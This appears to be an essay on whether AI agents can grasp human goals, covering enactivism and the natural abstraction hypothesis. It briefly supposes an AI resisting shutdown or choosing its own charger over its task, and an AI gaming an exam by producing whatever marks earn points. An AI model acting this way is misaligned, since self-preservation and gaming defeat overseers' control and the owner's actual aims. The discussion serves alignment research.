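
A concept close enough to ours for conversation may still be dangerous in a goal. Suppose an AI's closest concept to harm is "injury that appears in a medical record". People could talk to it about accidents for years without noticing the difference. But if its goal were to minimize such injuries, it could make good progress by closing hospitals, because fewer injuries would then be recorded.

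## Can a goal mean anything to an agent that has nothing at stake?

An AI that closed hospitals to reduce recorded injuries would have a poor category of harm. Enactivists argue that even if its category matched the human one in every case, harm would still mean nothing to the AI, because nothing can harm it. Their argument starts from biology and takes several steps to get from a living cell to an agent with a goal.

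### From self-maintenance to sense-making

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that self-maintenance, which they called "autopoiesis", is what makes something alive. A cell makes the molecules it consists of, including those of its membrane, and the membrane keeps these molecules close enough to keep making one another. If the process stops, the cell falls apart. A car takes in fuel and gives off waste, as a cell does, but a factory made its parts and a mechanic replaces them.

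In *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) distinguished a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, its actual parts and their arrangement. A cell changes its structure all the time but remains a cell as long as its organisation survives. An outside event can trigger a change in a system, but the system's structure determines what that change is. The same flame, for example, melts wax and hardens clay. *Cognitive Theories of Maturana and Varela* explains that the structure also determines which events can trigger a change. Bees, for example, can see ultraviolet markings on flowers that have no effect on a human eye.

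Maturana concluded that no system science can study ever receives instructions. He defined an instructive interaction as one in which an outside influence alone determines the system's resulting state. We tell systems apart by their different responses to the same event, and instructable systems would all respond in the same way, so the systems we study can't be instructable. He therefore thought that describing information as passing into a system is at best a metaphor.

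Organisms still fit their surroundings well, which Maturana explained by structural coupling. Each trigger from the surroundings can slightly change the organism's structure, and the changed structure then responds to the next trigger. A foot grows a callus where the shoe rubs, and the shoe stretches where the foot presses, though neither contains a description of the other.

In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson connects meaning with staying alive. To stay alive, an organism has to take in some substances and keep out others, so things are good or bad for it depending on how they affect its survival. Sugar is food only for something that can live on it, though it would be the same molecule if nothing were alive. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin is already doing what Thompson calls sense-making. He thinks minds are an enriched form of the organisation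 found in all living things.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, apply this account to machines. They ask how features of the world could be significant for an artificial system itself, not just for its designer or an observer. For this, they require that the system produce and sustain its own identity, which they call constitutive autonomy, and that it be adaptive. Giving a program a robot body to control isn't enough, they argue, because sensors and motors don't by themselves give the robot anything to care about.

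Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain the two requirements in *The Problem of Meaning*. An autonomous system is a network of processes in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is precarious because its processes would break down without this mutual support. An adaptive system also detects when it is heading toward breakdown and acts in time to prevent it. The plant robot meets neither requirement. It may return to its charger when the battery runs low, but if it didn't, its parts would stay intact until somebody plugged it in.

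### Does a specification instruct the agent?

If Maturana is right, the owner's request to keep the plants healthy is an outside event that triggers a change in the robot, and the robot's structure determines what that change is. The request does not convey what she means by "healthy" to the robot. On this view, a formula, a reward or a set of photographs would also trigger changes in the agent without instructing it, as would any other specification.

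This description fits well the robots that still went for the soup when researchers asked for the tomato sauce. Words affected the robots' behavior, but their training had determined what the effect would be.

But Maturana's thesis applies to every system, including a pocket calculator. Pressing the keys only triggers changes, and the circuits determine what appears on the display. The calculator still gives the sum the user asked for. So a system can do exactly what a specification says even though, in Maturana's sense, nobody has instructed it. He rules out only messages that would work on any receiver, and people who give instructions don't expect that, so they choose someone who knows the language.

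One could reply that training changes the structure itself. An engineer can correct the robot until it responds well to "healthy". Maturana's own view of adaptation leaves room for this. *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* quotes his definition, in which a changeable system's interactions select a structure that matches its surroundings, unless they destroy the system first. This describes training fairly well. Maturana could add that each correction depends on the weights the network already has, so training is a long series of triggers.

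Engineers can also copy the same weights directly into a thousand robots of the same model. The robots then all have the same network, whatever they had learned before. This comes very close to the instructive interaction that Maturana thought impossible. He could answer that the robots' memory chips must have the right structure to accept the weights, or that loading them replaces the old system with a new one. Even so, people can clearly decide which numbers go into a machine, though they don't know which numbers would give it the category of a healthy plant.

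Training finds parameters that work only for the cases it includes. The CoinRun agents fitted their surroundings very well as long as the coin was at the end of the level. Structural determinism is therefore a useful warning that the effect of a specification depends on what training has put into the agent. A representationalist can accept this warning without accepting any claims about life.

### Stakes, bodies and histories

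Enactivist writing tends to combine two claims. The *stakes claim* is that nothing has meaning for a system that doesn't maintain itself. The *history claim* is that an agent's categories reflect its body and its past.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) gives a good illustration of the history claim. A paramecium, which is a single-celled organism, and a porpoise both live in water, but they have to deal with different properties of it. At the paramecium's size, water is like syrup, and the organism has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices the viscosity, but it needs a shape that lets water flow past.

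A metal robot as small as a paramecium would also have to drill, although it has no metabolism and nothing to lose, because the need to drill comes from size, not from being alive. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) makes a similar point about categories such as "graspable" and "climbable", which depend on what a body can do. A robot on wheels might do well to put stairs in the same category as walls, and a robot with legs would not, whether or not either is afraid of falling.

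An agent's past can shape its categories in the same way. The maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line because of its training, and the plant-disease networks used the backdrop because they had learned from photographs in which it correlated with the disease. None of these systems maintained itself, so the claim about history can be true even if the claim about stakes is false. Experiments are needed to show how much having a body matters, but systems without bodies do acquire many human-like categories.

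For someone who sets goals, the history claim is more troublesome than the stakes claim because it explains why the robot's category might fail to match the owner's. If only the stakes claim were true, the robot could have exactly the owner's category and act on it perfectly, but an enactivist would still say the goal belonged to the owner and not the robot.

### Habits instead of metabolism

Building a robot that produces its own body has proved difficult, so Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, suggested that a robot might have habits at stake instead. Kiverstein and colleagues explain that a habit such as a morning coffee or cigarette sustains itself, because each repetition makes the person's brain, muscles and surroundings a little better suited to the next. If she stops for long enough, the habit may disappear. Things can therefore be good or bad for a habit, and what is good for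 the habit can be bad for the organism, as with smoking. An agent with such self-sustaining patterns has *sensorimotor autonomy*.

Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe such agents with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems stay in their typical states. But the mathematics also describes two pendulums swinging in sync, so they add that an agent must choose between actions based on their expected results. A simulated bacterium has learned to seek out food in this way. Critics object that the mathematics can't capture how an organism's history changes it. Kiverstein and colleagues think more flexible models could, but acknowledge that they know of none that have been built yet.

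In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require an agent to have a web of habits that depend on one another. A single habit, they say, resembles a parasite more than a subject. Mutual dependence also lets them explain functions without appealing to the past. On their account, the heart has the function of pumping blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body currently rely on it to do so. Swampman, an accidental replica of a person, would therefore have a heart with a function from the moment he appeared.

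Barandiaran and Rama then describe a goal as a constraint on habits. A habit shapes how the body moves, whereas a goal temporarily shapes which habits an agent uses and how it adjusts them. Goals also serve other goals. Fetching the can serves watering, for example, and the chain leads up to the maintenance of the whole web. Behaviour directed at a goal has to meet three conditions:

- the agent starts the action because of the goal;
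- it adjusts the action, or tries something else, when something gets in the way;
- it stops when it has succeeded, and otherwise carries on or gives up in a way that makes sense given the goal.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make. After finding a toy several times in one place, a baby may watch someone hide it in another and still reach toward the first place. They treat this as poor coordination between the baby's goal and its habit of reaching, so the baby has failed by the standard of its own activity and not just by the experimenter's.

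A robot could meet the three conditions with nothing at stake. It could start watering because the soil is dry, use the bathroom tap when the kitchen tap is stuck, and stop when the soil is moist. It would lack only the self-sustaining web. If its weights stay fixed, it doesn't get worse at watering through lack of practice. A robot that keeps learning might get worse, since networks can lose old skills as they acquire new ones. It would then come closer to having habits in the enactivist sense.

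This might not please its owner, because the robot would have a stake in its habit of watering rather than in the plants. If it watered them every morning at nine, a request to let the cactus dry out would be bad for the habit, even if it was good for the cactus.

### Who sets the standard?

Rafiee and Sutton compare today's methods with the enactivist ideal by asking whether a system judges how well it is doing, and whether the standard for that judgement comes from the system itself. They say that neither is true in supervised learning, because people supply the correct outputs. A control system, such as a thermostat, continually compares the present state with a target, but someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learning agent goes further and judges its actions by what they lead to over time, though its designer still defines the reward.

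Some researchers reward agents for learning to predict or control their surroundings. This makes the agent less dependent on a specific task, but a designer has still decided that prediction or control matters. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactivist sense remains unrealised. They also leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent. It could concern its battery charge, the condition of its hardware or the skills it has learned.

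An outside origin doesn't obviously disqualify a standard. Evolution, for example, gave bacteria their preference for sugar. An enactivist can reply that a bacterium's standard and its existence depend on each other. A bacterium that preferred poison would soon die, whereas a game-playing program could earn points for losing and its computer would run just as well. This is a real difference in why the standard exists and what maintains it, but it doesn't show that the program can't pursue anything.

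### Is relevance computable?

Jaeger and colleagues make the stronger claim that no algorithm can fully work out what is relevant. They contrast small worlds, in which someone has already defined the problem and the possible moves, with the large world in which organisms live. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn a vague situation into a definite one. The plant robot, for example, would have to notice that soil and light matter, and perhaps that a cracked pot or the neighbour's cat does too.

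They give several reasons why no algorithm could do this in general. A situation can be divided up in endlessly many ways, so there is no complete list of the features that might matter. The features that matter in different situations have nothing in common that a rule could pick out. An agent that treats the choice of what to consider as another search problem must first choose what to consider in that search, and so on without end. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system contains truths it can't prove. They say algorithms can imitate parts of the process but can't capture all of it.

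These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could write down a complete theory of relevance, but organisms don't have one either. An organism that had to work out what to consider before considering anything would get stuck in the same regress. On Jaeger and colleagues' own account, a bacterium escapes it because trial and error over countless generations has left it with responses that usually work. Training can give a network such responses too. The household robot that had to throw away the spoiled cartons did not need a list of everything that might be relevant in a kitchen. It may overlook something important, but so may a person. The comparison with Gödel is only an analogy, since his theorem is about what formal systems can prove, not how well a trained system can cope with a kitchen.

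Jaeger and colleagues would answer that someone else set the target of the training. They also argue that a system that can't perish, or at least suffer damage, has no reason to act, and that an algorithm runs only because something outside starts it. These are versions of the claim that a goal can't mean anything to an agent with nothing at stake. They may show that relevance for a machine is always relevance to somebody else's goal, but they don't show that a machine can't compute relevance.

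### States that depend on goals

What is relevant to an agent seems to depend on what it is trying to do. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) models this idea mathematically. Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually begin with a list of states, such as the possible positions in a game, and then attach rewards to them. Amir and colleagues instead begin with the goal and derive the states from it.

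An experience is a sequence of observations and actions:

h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

A way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others, so it gives a probability distribution over experiences. A goal g is a ranking of these distributions. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B for the goal. If B is also at least as good as A, the two are equivalent, written A ∼ B. A state is then a set of all the distributions that are equivalent to one another. If Δ(H) stands for all distributions over experiences, the goal divides them into the states

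S = Δ(H) / ∼

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) uses six routes from someone's home to a park to illustrate how her goal determines which differences between them matter. If she only wants to reach the park, the routes are all equally good and belong to one state. If she also wants coffee on the way, they fall into two states, depending on whether they pass her café.

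The same happens with plants. Suppose a fern survives with probability 0.9 if it is watered every day or every third day, and with probability 0.2 if it is watered once a month. A robot whose only goal is to keep the fern alive needs two states, one for the first two routines and one for the third. If its goal also includes saving water, it has a reason to distinguish all three.

Real agents can't detect every small difference, so the 2025 paper lets them ignore differences in probability up to some limit ε. For example, three routines might keep the fern alive with probabilities of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88. If ε is 0.05, the first counts as equivalent to the second, and the second to the third, but the first and third aren't equivalent because they differ by 0.08. The routines no longer divide neatly into states, so the model needs another rule for where one state ends and the next begins.

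Amir, Niv and Langdon also applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, in which rats sniffed an odour and then chose between two wells. The wells differed in how much sugar water they gave or how long it took to arrive. The researchers described each rat's goal with three weights, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side, and fitted these weights to its choices. The weights for amount and delay were significantly larger than for simulated rats that chose at random. This shows that a simple goal can be recovered from behaviour if the list of candidates is short, but not that the rats' own categories came from their goals.

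*States as goal-directed concepts* (2023), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that the model takes the possible actions and observations as given, and so leaves them to be explained. In the rat study, for example, "big amount" was already one of the observations.

The model also has trouble with a kind of goal that people often have. Its goals rank experiences, so they can't rank one situation above another if both would lead to exactly the same experiences. The people who paid for the plaque on the spacecraft had such a goal, and so does a plant owner who wants living ferns, not just a month of convincing photographs.

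The 2025 paper places the model between the representational and enactivist accounts. Like enactivists, it treats the agent's world as partly a product of the agent's goals. But nothing in the equations represents the agent as alive or able to die. The paper's suggestion about where goals come from doesn't mention survival either. It suggests that an agent could favour goals that give it states it can reach with small changes in behaviour, as a chess player early in a game aims to control the centre rather than give checkmate.

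This matters for specifying goals because an agent may already have been trained for something else when its owner gives it an instruction. A robot trained to produce green leaves had no reason to distinguish leaves that grew green from leaves that were painted green. If its owner then asks for "healthy" plants, the robot's closest category may include both.

### Should AI be the same kind of being as people?

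In *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Michael Cannon asks how the things that are relevant to people could become relevant to an AI, so that it wouldn't consider getting rid of humanity as a solution to climate change. He thinks work on aligning AI with human values should start with this question. Most researchers, he says, start by trying to find the right way to define the objective. He includes Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour.

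His first argument runs as follows:

1. What has value for a being depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to a being depends on the kind of being it is.
3. So what has value for a being depends on the kind of being it is.

The second argument begins with this conclusion:

1. What has value for a being depends on the kind of being it is.
2. If two beings are similar in kind, they will have shared values.
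3. So if AI and humans are similar in kind, they will have shared values.

Cannon therefore recommends making AI as similar to humans as possible. It would have a body and live in a physical and social environment, and its mind would extend into the tools it uses. It would also be a precarious living system that has to keep itself alive.

The first argument is plausible if "depends" means "depends partly". People are all the same kind of being and still value different things, because their histories and circumstances differ. But on that reading, the second premise of the second argument doesn't follow, and Cannon gives a reason to doubt it. He concedes that humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten them all. He says that similarity doesn't guarantee alignment but may help an AI understand what the problem is, which is a weaker claim than the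 one in his argument.

The phrase "shared values" is also ambiguous. Two bacteria in the same drop of water both value sugar, but each values it for itself, and what one eats the other can't have. If value comes from self-maintenance, as enactivists hold, beings of the same kind may compete because they need the same things.

Even if the second argument worked, it would show that similarity is one way to get shared values, not that it is the only way. A gardener can learn what is good for an orchid, and work hard to provide it, without being like an orchid.

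Cannon also admits that AI is useful partly because it is a tireless machine, and that it would lose this advantage as it became more like a person. For example, a robot that was enough like its owner might also want to be away for the month. He describes a range from "low bandwidth" alignment, in which a machine reasons as people do but remains a machine, to "high bandwidth" alignment between similar beings. He thinks one could try to make a machine somewhat more like people and still specify its objective carefully.

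A more serious worry is that an agent with its own stakes would have its own goals. Cannon quotes Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with almost any objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. For a coffee machine, staying on is only a means to making coffee, but for an agent that met Froese and Ziemke's requirements, continuing to exist would be the basis of everything else that mattered to it. If there were only enough electricity for either the grow lamp or its own charger, the plant robot would have a reason unrelated to the plants to choose the charger.

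Enactivists can reply that people have stakes of their own and still care for others. Parents and nurses often put someone else's needs first, and Kiverstein and colleagues emphasise that many human concerns come from social life and extend well beyond survival. But human care developed through a long history of evolution and upbringing. A precarious body alone wouldn't reproduce that history, and some precarious creatures care only for themselves.

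### What representationalists object to

Representationalists can object that self-maintenance explains why something matters to an organism but not what its internal states are about. Jaeger and colleagues come close to conceding this. They say that a bacterium can fail to find food but is too simple to have a wrong model of the world, and that only more complex agents can be mistaken or deluded. A representationalist would say that the goal of keeping plants healthy needs a state that can be wrong about a plant. Someone could know what keeps the robot going without knowing whether that state was about health or about green leaves.

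Enactivists reply that information doesn't explain meaning either. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that a state can correlate with something in the environment without meaning anything to the system it belongs to. Most representationalists agree that correlation isn't enough, so many appeal to functions that come from evolution or learning. The two sides disagree about whether a function acquired in training belongs to the system or only to its designer. Enactivists need a further reason to say that evolution can give an organism functions of its own but training can't do the same for a robot. The best candidate is self-maintenance, but the two sides already disagree about whether it is necessary.

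Another objection is that people have goals that do nothing for their survival or even work against it, as when they risk their lives for strangers. Enactivists can answer that people maintain more than their bodies, including their habits, skills and place among other people. This is a good answer, but it lets more agents count as having something at stake. If an agent's way of acting can be at stake instead of its life, an artificial agent could have something at stake without being alive. Kiverstein and colleagues welcome that possibility because they hope to build such an agent.

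It is also unclear what practical difference stakes would make. Froese and Ziemke, whose main concern is to understand natural minds, allow that the limits they find in current robots might not matter to engineers. But they expect that understanding living systems better will help people build more robust and flexible machines. Rafiee and Sutton give an example where the difference might show. A system that has learned the order of traffic lights from videos can predict the next colour, but when the light breaks it may be unable to work out what to do. An agent that has learned by acting could investigate the fault or stop the traffic.

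This is a good argument for letting agents learn from the effects of their own actions, but it doesn't show that they need anything at stake. A robot that had practised on hundreds of broken lights could become very good at dealing with them without ever being in danger. An enactivist could still insist that the repaired light would mean nothing to the robot. In that sense of meaning, an agent can understand a goal well enough to achieve it even if the goal means nothing to it.

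## Are some categories forced on every good predictor?

Agents with different bodies and histories can form different categories, as with the wheeled robot that puts stairs in the same category as walls. But the agents live in the same world, which could also make their categories more alike. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many different learners will arrive at the same high-level categories because the world is structured so that learners with those categories do better. If this is true, the plant owner can expect her robot to have counterparts of many of her categories, and expect those counterparts to match hers in new cases too.

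The hypothesis is mainly the work of John Wentworth, who also raised the pointers problem. *The Plan − 2025 Update* explains the focus on it by saying that so many plans for making AI safe get stuck on this point. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten researchers work in the field full-time.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction by Wentworth and David Lorell, argues for the hypothesis from the way people learn words. A one-megabyte picture has eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible pictures, and a rule for "dog" has to classify each one. Someone who considered every possible rule would need about as many labelled examples as there are pictures. People usually need between one and five. So they must have done nearly all the work of narrowing down the rules before they heard the word, by noticing patterns in what they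 saw. And since no two people see the same dogs, they must find the same pattern in different samples.

This is a good argument that people converge, but people also have similar brains. For neural networks, *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists other reasons to expect convergence. Training tends to favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. The paper also notes it is unclear how far the convergence goes.

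### Natural latents

Two models can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can still be sure that its latent variables will translate into another's.

They illustrate the idea with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines now contain everything that can be learned about either picture from the other, and nothing else.

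In general, let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: the parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The green lines meet both conditions. Someone who knows them learns nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's purple lines, and anyone can read the green lines off either picture. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions too. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner, and once we know the temperature, we learn nothing about the jostling of molecules in one corner from the jostling in another.

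The central theorem concerns any variable M that makes the two parts independent and any quantity R that we can read from either part alone. It states that M determines R. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose M has the value m, and let p be the probability that R then has some particular value r.
2. R equals r exactly when f₁(X₁) = r, and also exactly when f₂(X₂) = r. So each of these events has probability p, and so does their happening together.
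3. Given M = m, the parts are independent, so the probability of both events is p × p.
4. Therefore p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1.

Once we know M, every value of R is either certain or impossible, so M fixes R.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that makes the two parts independent. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so they express the same information in different ways, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

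No condition weaker than redundancy would guarantee that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. To be sure of a match with either choice, Alice needs a latent that is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

Real cases only approximate these conditions. Let ε_med be the number of bits of information that one part still gives about the other when we know M. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty, also in bits, that either part alone leaves about R. (A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.) The uncertainty about R that remains when we know M is then

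H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

so small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the translation. However, Wentworth and Lorell assume throughout that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂. They also assume that the agents divide the world into these two parts in the same way.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose that Carol is about to flip a coin 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. She doesn't know its bias b, the probability of heads, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Each batch also reveals the bias quite precisely, since the share of heads has a standard error of

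√(b(1 − b) / 1000) ≤ 0.5 / √1000 ≈ 0.016

If the first batch contains 700 heads, the second will usually contain between 660 and 740. A predictor that sees the first batch and does well on the second must retain the coin's bias, or information from which the bias can be calculated. Two good predictors will therefore share this variable, whatever else their models contain.

They will share it only to about the precision of the batches. No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly, so in their numerical example Wentworth and Lorell use a coarser quantity for R, which is whether heads or tails had the majority in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this majority, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

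Rounding the bias would make it easier to estimate from one batch, but the rounded figure would no longer fully explain the resemblance between the batches. So the agents are sure to share only a slightly imprecise category. They will agree that a coin with a bias of 0.7 favours heads, but they may disagree about a coin with a bias of 0.501, and a goal that depended on coins so close to fair would not translate reliably.

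If there are only three flips and each is a part, there is no natural latent. One flip gives very little evidence of the bias, so the bias fails redundancy. Any other candidate would have to be readable from the first flip, so it would amount to the result of that flip, which can't be read from the other two. A natural latent requires a lot of repeated evidence. That is why Wentworth and Lorell compare random sets of 1,000 or more dogs when they apply the idea to dogs. It is clear from 1,000 dogs that dogs usually have four legs, but not from a single dog, which may have three.

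Which variables are natural also depends on how we divide the world into parts. Within one cylinder of gas, we can measure the temperature, pressure and density from any region. Two cylinders that push against each other through a piston reach the same pressure but may differ in temperature and density, so only pressure is natural across the two. A change in the world can also make a variable natural. In a simple model of a magnet, distant regions have nothing in common when neighbouring atoms influence each other weakly. If the influence becomes strong enough, most of the atoms line up, and we can measure their common direction from any large region.

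This leaves a way for an agent's needs to shape its categories. A robot that has to predict one leaf of a fern from another will find that the leaves share a species, a pot and a watering routine, but if it has to predict one fern from another in a different house, it will find that they share only the species. Both sets of shared facts are natural variables, the first over the leaves of one fern and the second over ferns in different houses.

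### Containing a category and using it

The theorem shows only that Bob's latent contains Alice's. If Bob remembers each of the first 1,000 flips, his memory contains the bias, but he may never have worked it out. The critique *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* makes this complaint about the whole theory.

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents. First, a system with limited memory that doesn't know what it will have to predict should keep the smallest summary that might be relevant, and a natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent. Second, a natural latent is the most informative variable that can be read from any one part, so it suits a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs. These arguments are intuitive and are not theorems. They also don't fully explain how people think about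 dogs. The natural latent over dogs would include the dog genome, which is more than a gigabyte of information that hardly any dog owner knows. People still organise their beliefs as if some such set of general facts existed, and Wentworth and Lorell treat the reason as an open question.

The assumption of equal predictions may matter more than it seems to. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for one class of models, nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. By the usual measure of closeness between probability distributions, two models can both be as close as we like to the best possible fit and still represent their inputs in entirely different ways. Under a stricter measure, the representations do have to be similar. Good predictions alone are therefore weak evidence that a network is organised as we would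 organise it. This is consistent with Wentworth and Lorell, because two representations can contain the same information in very different arrangements.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) starts from how information is used. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text fetched. Facts that bear on several questions should go into a shared notebook, because otherwise the clerk will sometimes fetch them twice.

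Kirchner (2026) works through a small case in *Elementary Condensation*. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit of information, and so is each choice of word. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to read under three ways of filing them.

| Question about | Least possible | Each word in full, no shared notebook | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
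|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| all three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the filing that puts the topic under all three words reaches the minimum for every question. In the last column, the notebook for word 1 must also include the topic, so the clerk reads the topic twice whenever a question covers word 1 and another word.

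Eisenstat proved that any two filings that reach the minimum for every question must largely agree. If we choose any set of words and collect, from each filing, all the notebooks tagged with at least those words, the contents of one collection determine the contents of the other. An approximate version of the result covers filings that come close to the minimum.

In Kirchner's example, the topic is also a natural latent, since any word reveals it and the words are independent given it. The two theories differ when information has several levels. A natural latent is a single variable that all the parts share, whereas condensation produces a system of variables, including those that concern only one observation. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives the example of 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, arranged in two groups.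 A good condensation has variables for the centres of the clusters, others for the centres of the groups, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. This looks more like human categories, in which a plant can be a fern and also one particular fern. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is a special case of agreement between condensations.

According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain how agents come to share categories without assuming that one set is correct. But when the conditions of Eisenstat's theorem hold, it does imply one correct set, apart from differences in notation.

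The conditions are demanding, since a perfect condensation requires every shared variable to be readable from any single observation it helps to explain, which is redundancy again. Demski points out that some data can't be condensed well even approximately. The theory also doesn't account for how much computation is needed, so a notebook counts as useful even if working out the answer from it would take a thousand years.

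In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples than his own, which uses sums of dice rolls, and describes some that the theory doesn't yet handle well. In a picture of a tree, one variable might describe the overall shape and others the branches. These are easy to separate if the branches are tiny compared with the tree, but often the branches are larger. In another example, two people track something that wanders at random, and each notes its position at a few moments of their own choosing. Their notes don't match one for one, but a few of one person's notes together give a good estimate of any one of the other's. If an agent's categories were related to ours in this way, no single one would match "healthy", but a combination of a few might.

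Kirchner computed scores for features from small language models, but did not test the theory's main claim, that two good filings of the same model agree.

### Chairs, weeds and honesty

Coins and gases have little to do with most human goals. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups and trees, and very rarely discussing "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness", although much of the debate is about human values. It proposes working through a wider range, from a ball named Bluey to monogamy and consciousness.

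A reader of that essay doubts that "chair" is a natural category. Rocking chairs, bar stools and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, and are grouped together because one person can sit on each. Dogs, by contrast, resemble one another whatever anyone uses them for. The author accepts that categories depend on an agent's senses and goals, but hopes that some are so useful that nearly every agent will acquire them.

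A better reply for chairs in particular is that their use leaves traces in the world. The height of a seat reflects the length of human legs, and people sit on chairs that are otherwise very different. A learner that has to predict people's behavior therefore has a reason to group chairs together even if it can't sit, while one that only has to predict how wood burns has no such reason.

Words that express approval or disapproval are harder. A weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want where it is growing, so you couldn't discover the category by studying plants alone. Another reader of the essay makes this point about "pest", "contamination" and "honesty", which all include a judgement. An ambush in war deceives the enemy, but people who approve of it will hesitate to call it dishonest. A third reader worries that honesty may apply only between agents who deal with each other as partners.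 We don't think it's dishonest to trick ants into carrying poison home as food, and a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with us in the same way.

One reply to this, made in the discussion of Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), is that predicting people requires knowing what they value, so an AI that predicts people well will probably represent their values fairly explicitly. The plant robot can't find the category "weed" by examining plants, but it can by watching which plants the owner pulls up. In the theory's terms, the category is natural over gardeners' behaviour, not over plants.

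This seems right, but the robot could still end up with three good candidates for what its owner's "values" are: what she says she values, what she acts on, and what she would value after more thought. Each may help to predict her. And as the same reader says, there is no particular reason for the AI's own goals to follow any of them.

### Would a far better predictor use our categories?

Wentworth's best guess is that most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting a powerful AI's ontology to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this view about 10–20% weight. He thinks that if it is right, nobody could reliably give such an AI a goal in human terms, and a 99% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate.

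He illustrates the possibility with an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Human beings occur in the model as patterns in the fields, so human categories are present in some sense, but the AI never uses them in its reasoning. It could take a physics exam by predicting which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points, and then making those marks, without needing to understand the questions.

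One objection is that such an AI could predict what people would say if asked whether a plant was healthy. Another participant replies that this works only while there is a person to predict. During training, the AI might learn to predict the physical signals an overseer uses to express approval. Once the overseer is gone, the AI has to use some other pattern in the fields, which may have little to do with what she would have approved of. The objector answers that an AI trained on books would have constantly practiced extracting people's opinions from its model, so it should be good at this by the time anyone relies on it.

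The theorem about natural latents does not settle whether every good predictor must use certain categories. It requires any latent that makes the parts independent to contain the temperature of the room and the bias of the coin. An exact description of the fields does contain both, but the AI need not calculate either. And if the AI measures how the coin leaves the thumb on each flip, it can predict each result without needing the bias. Its probabilities then differ from Carol's, so the theorem doesn't apply.

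Another comment on Wentworth's post makes this a general objection. Human ontology comes with some prediction error, and an agent that aims for much smaller errors may need a very different ontology. It could still understand people perfectly well, but it would see them as creatures with a flawed model of the world.

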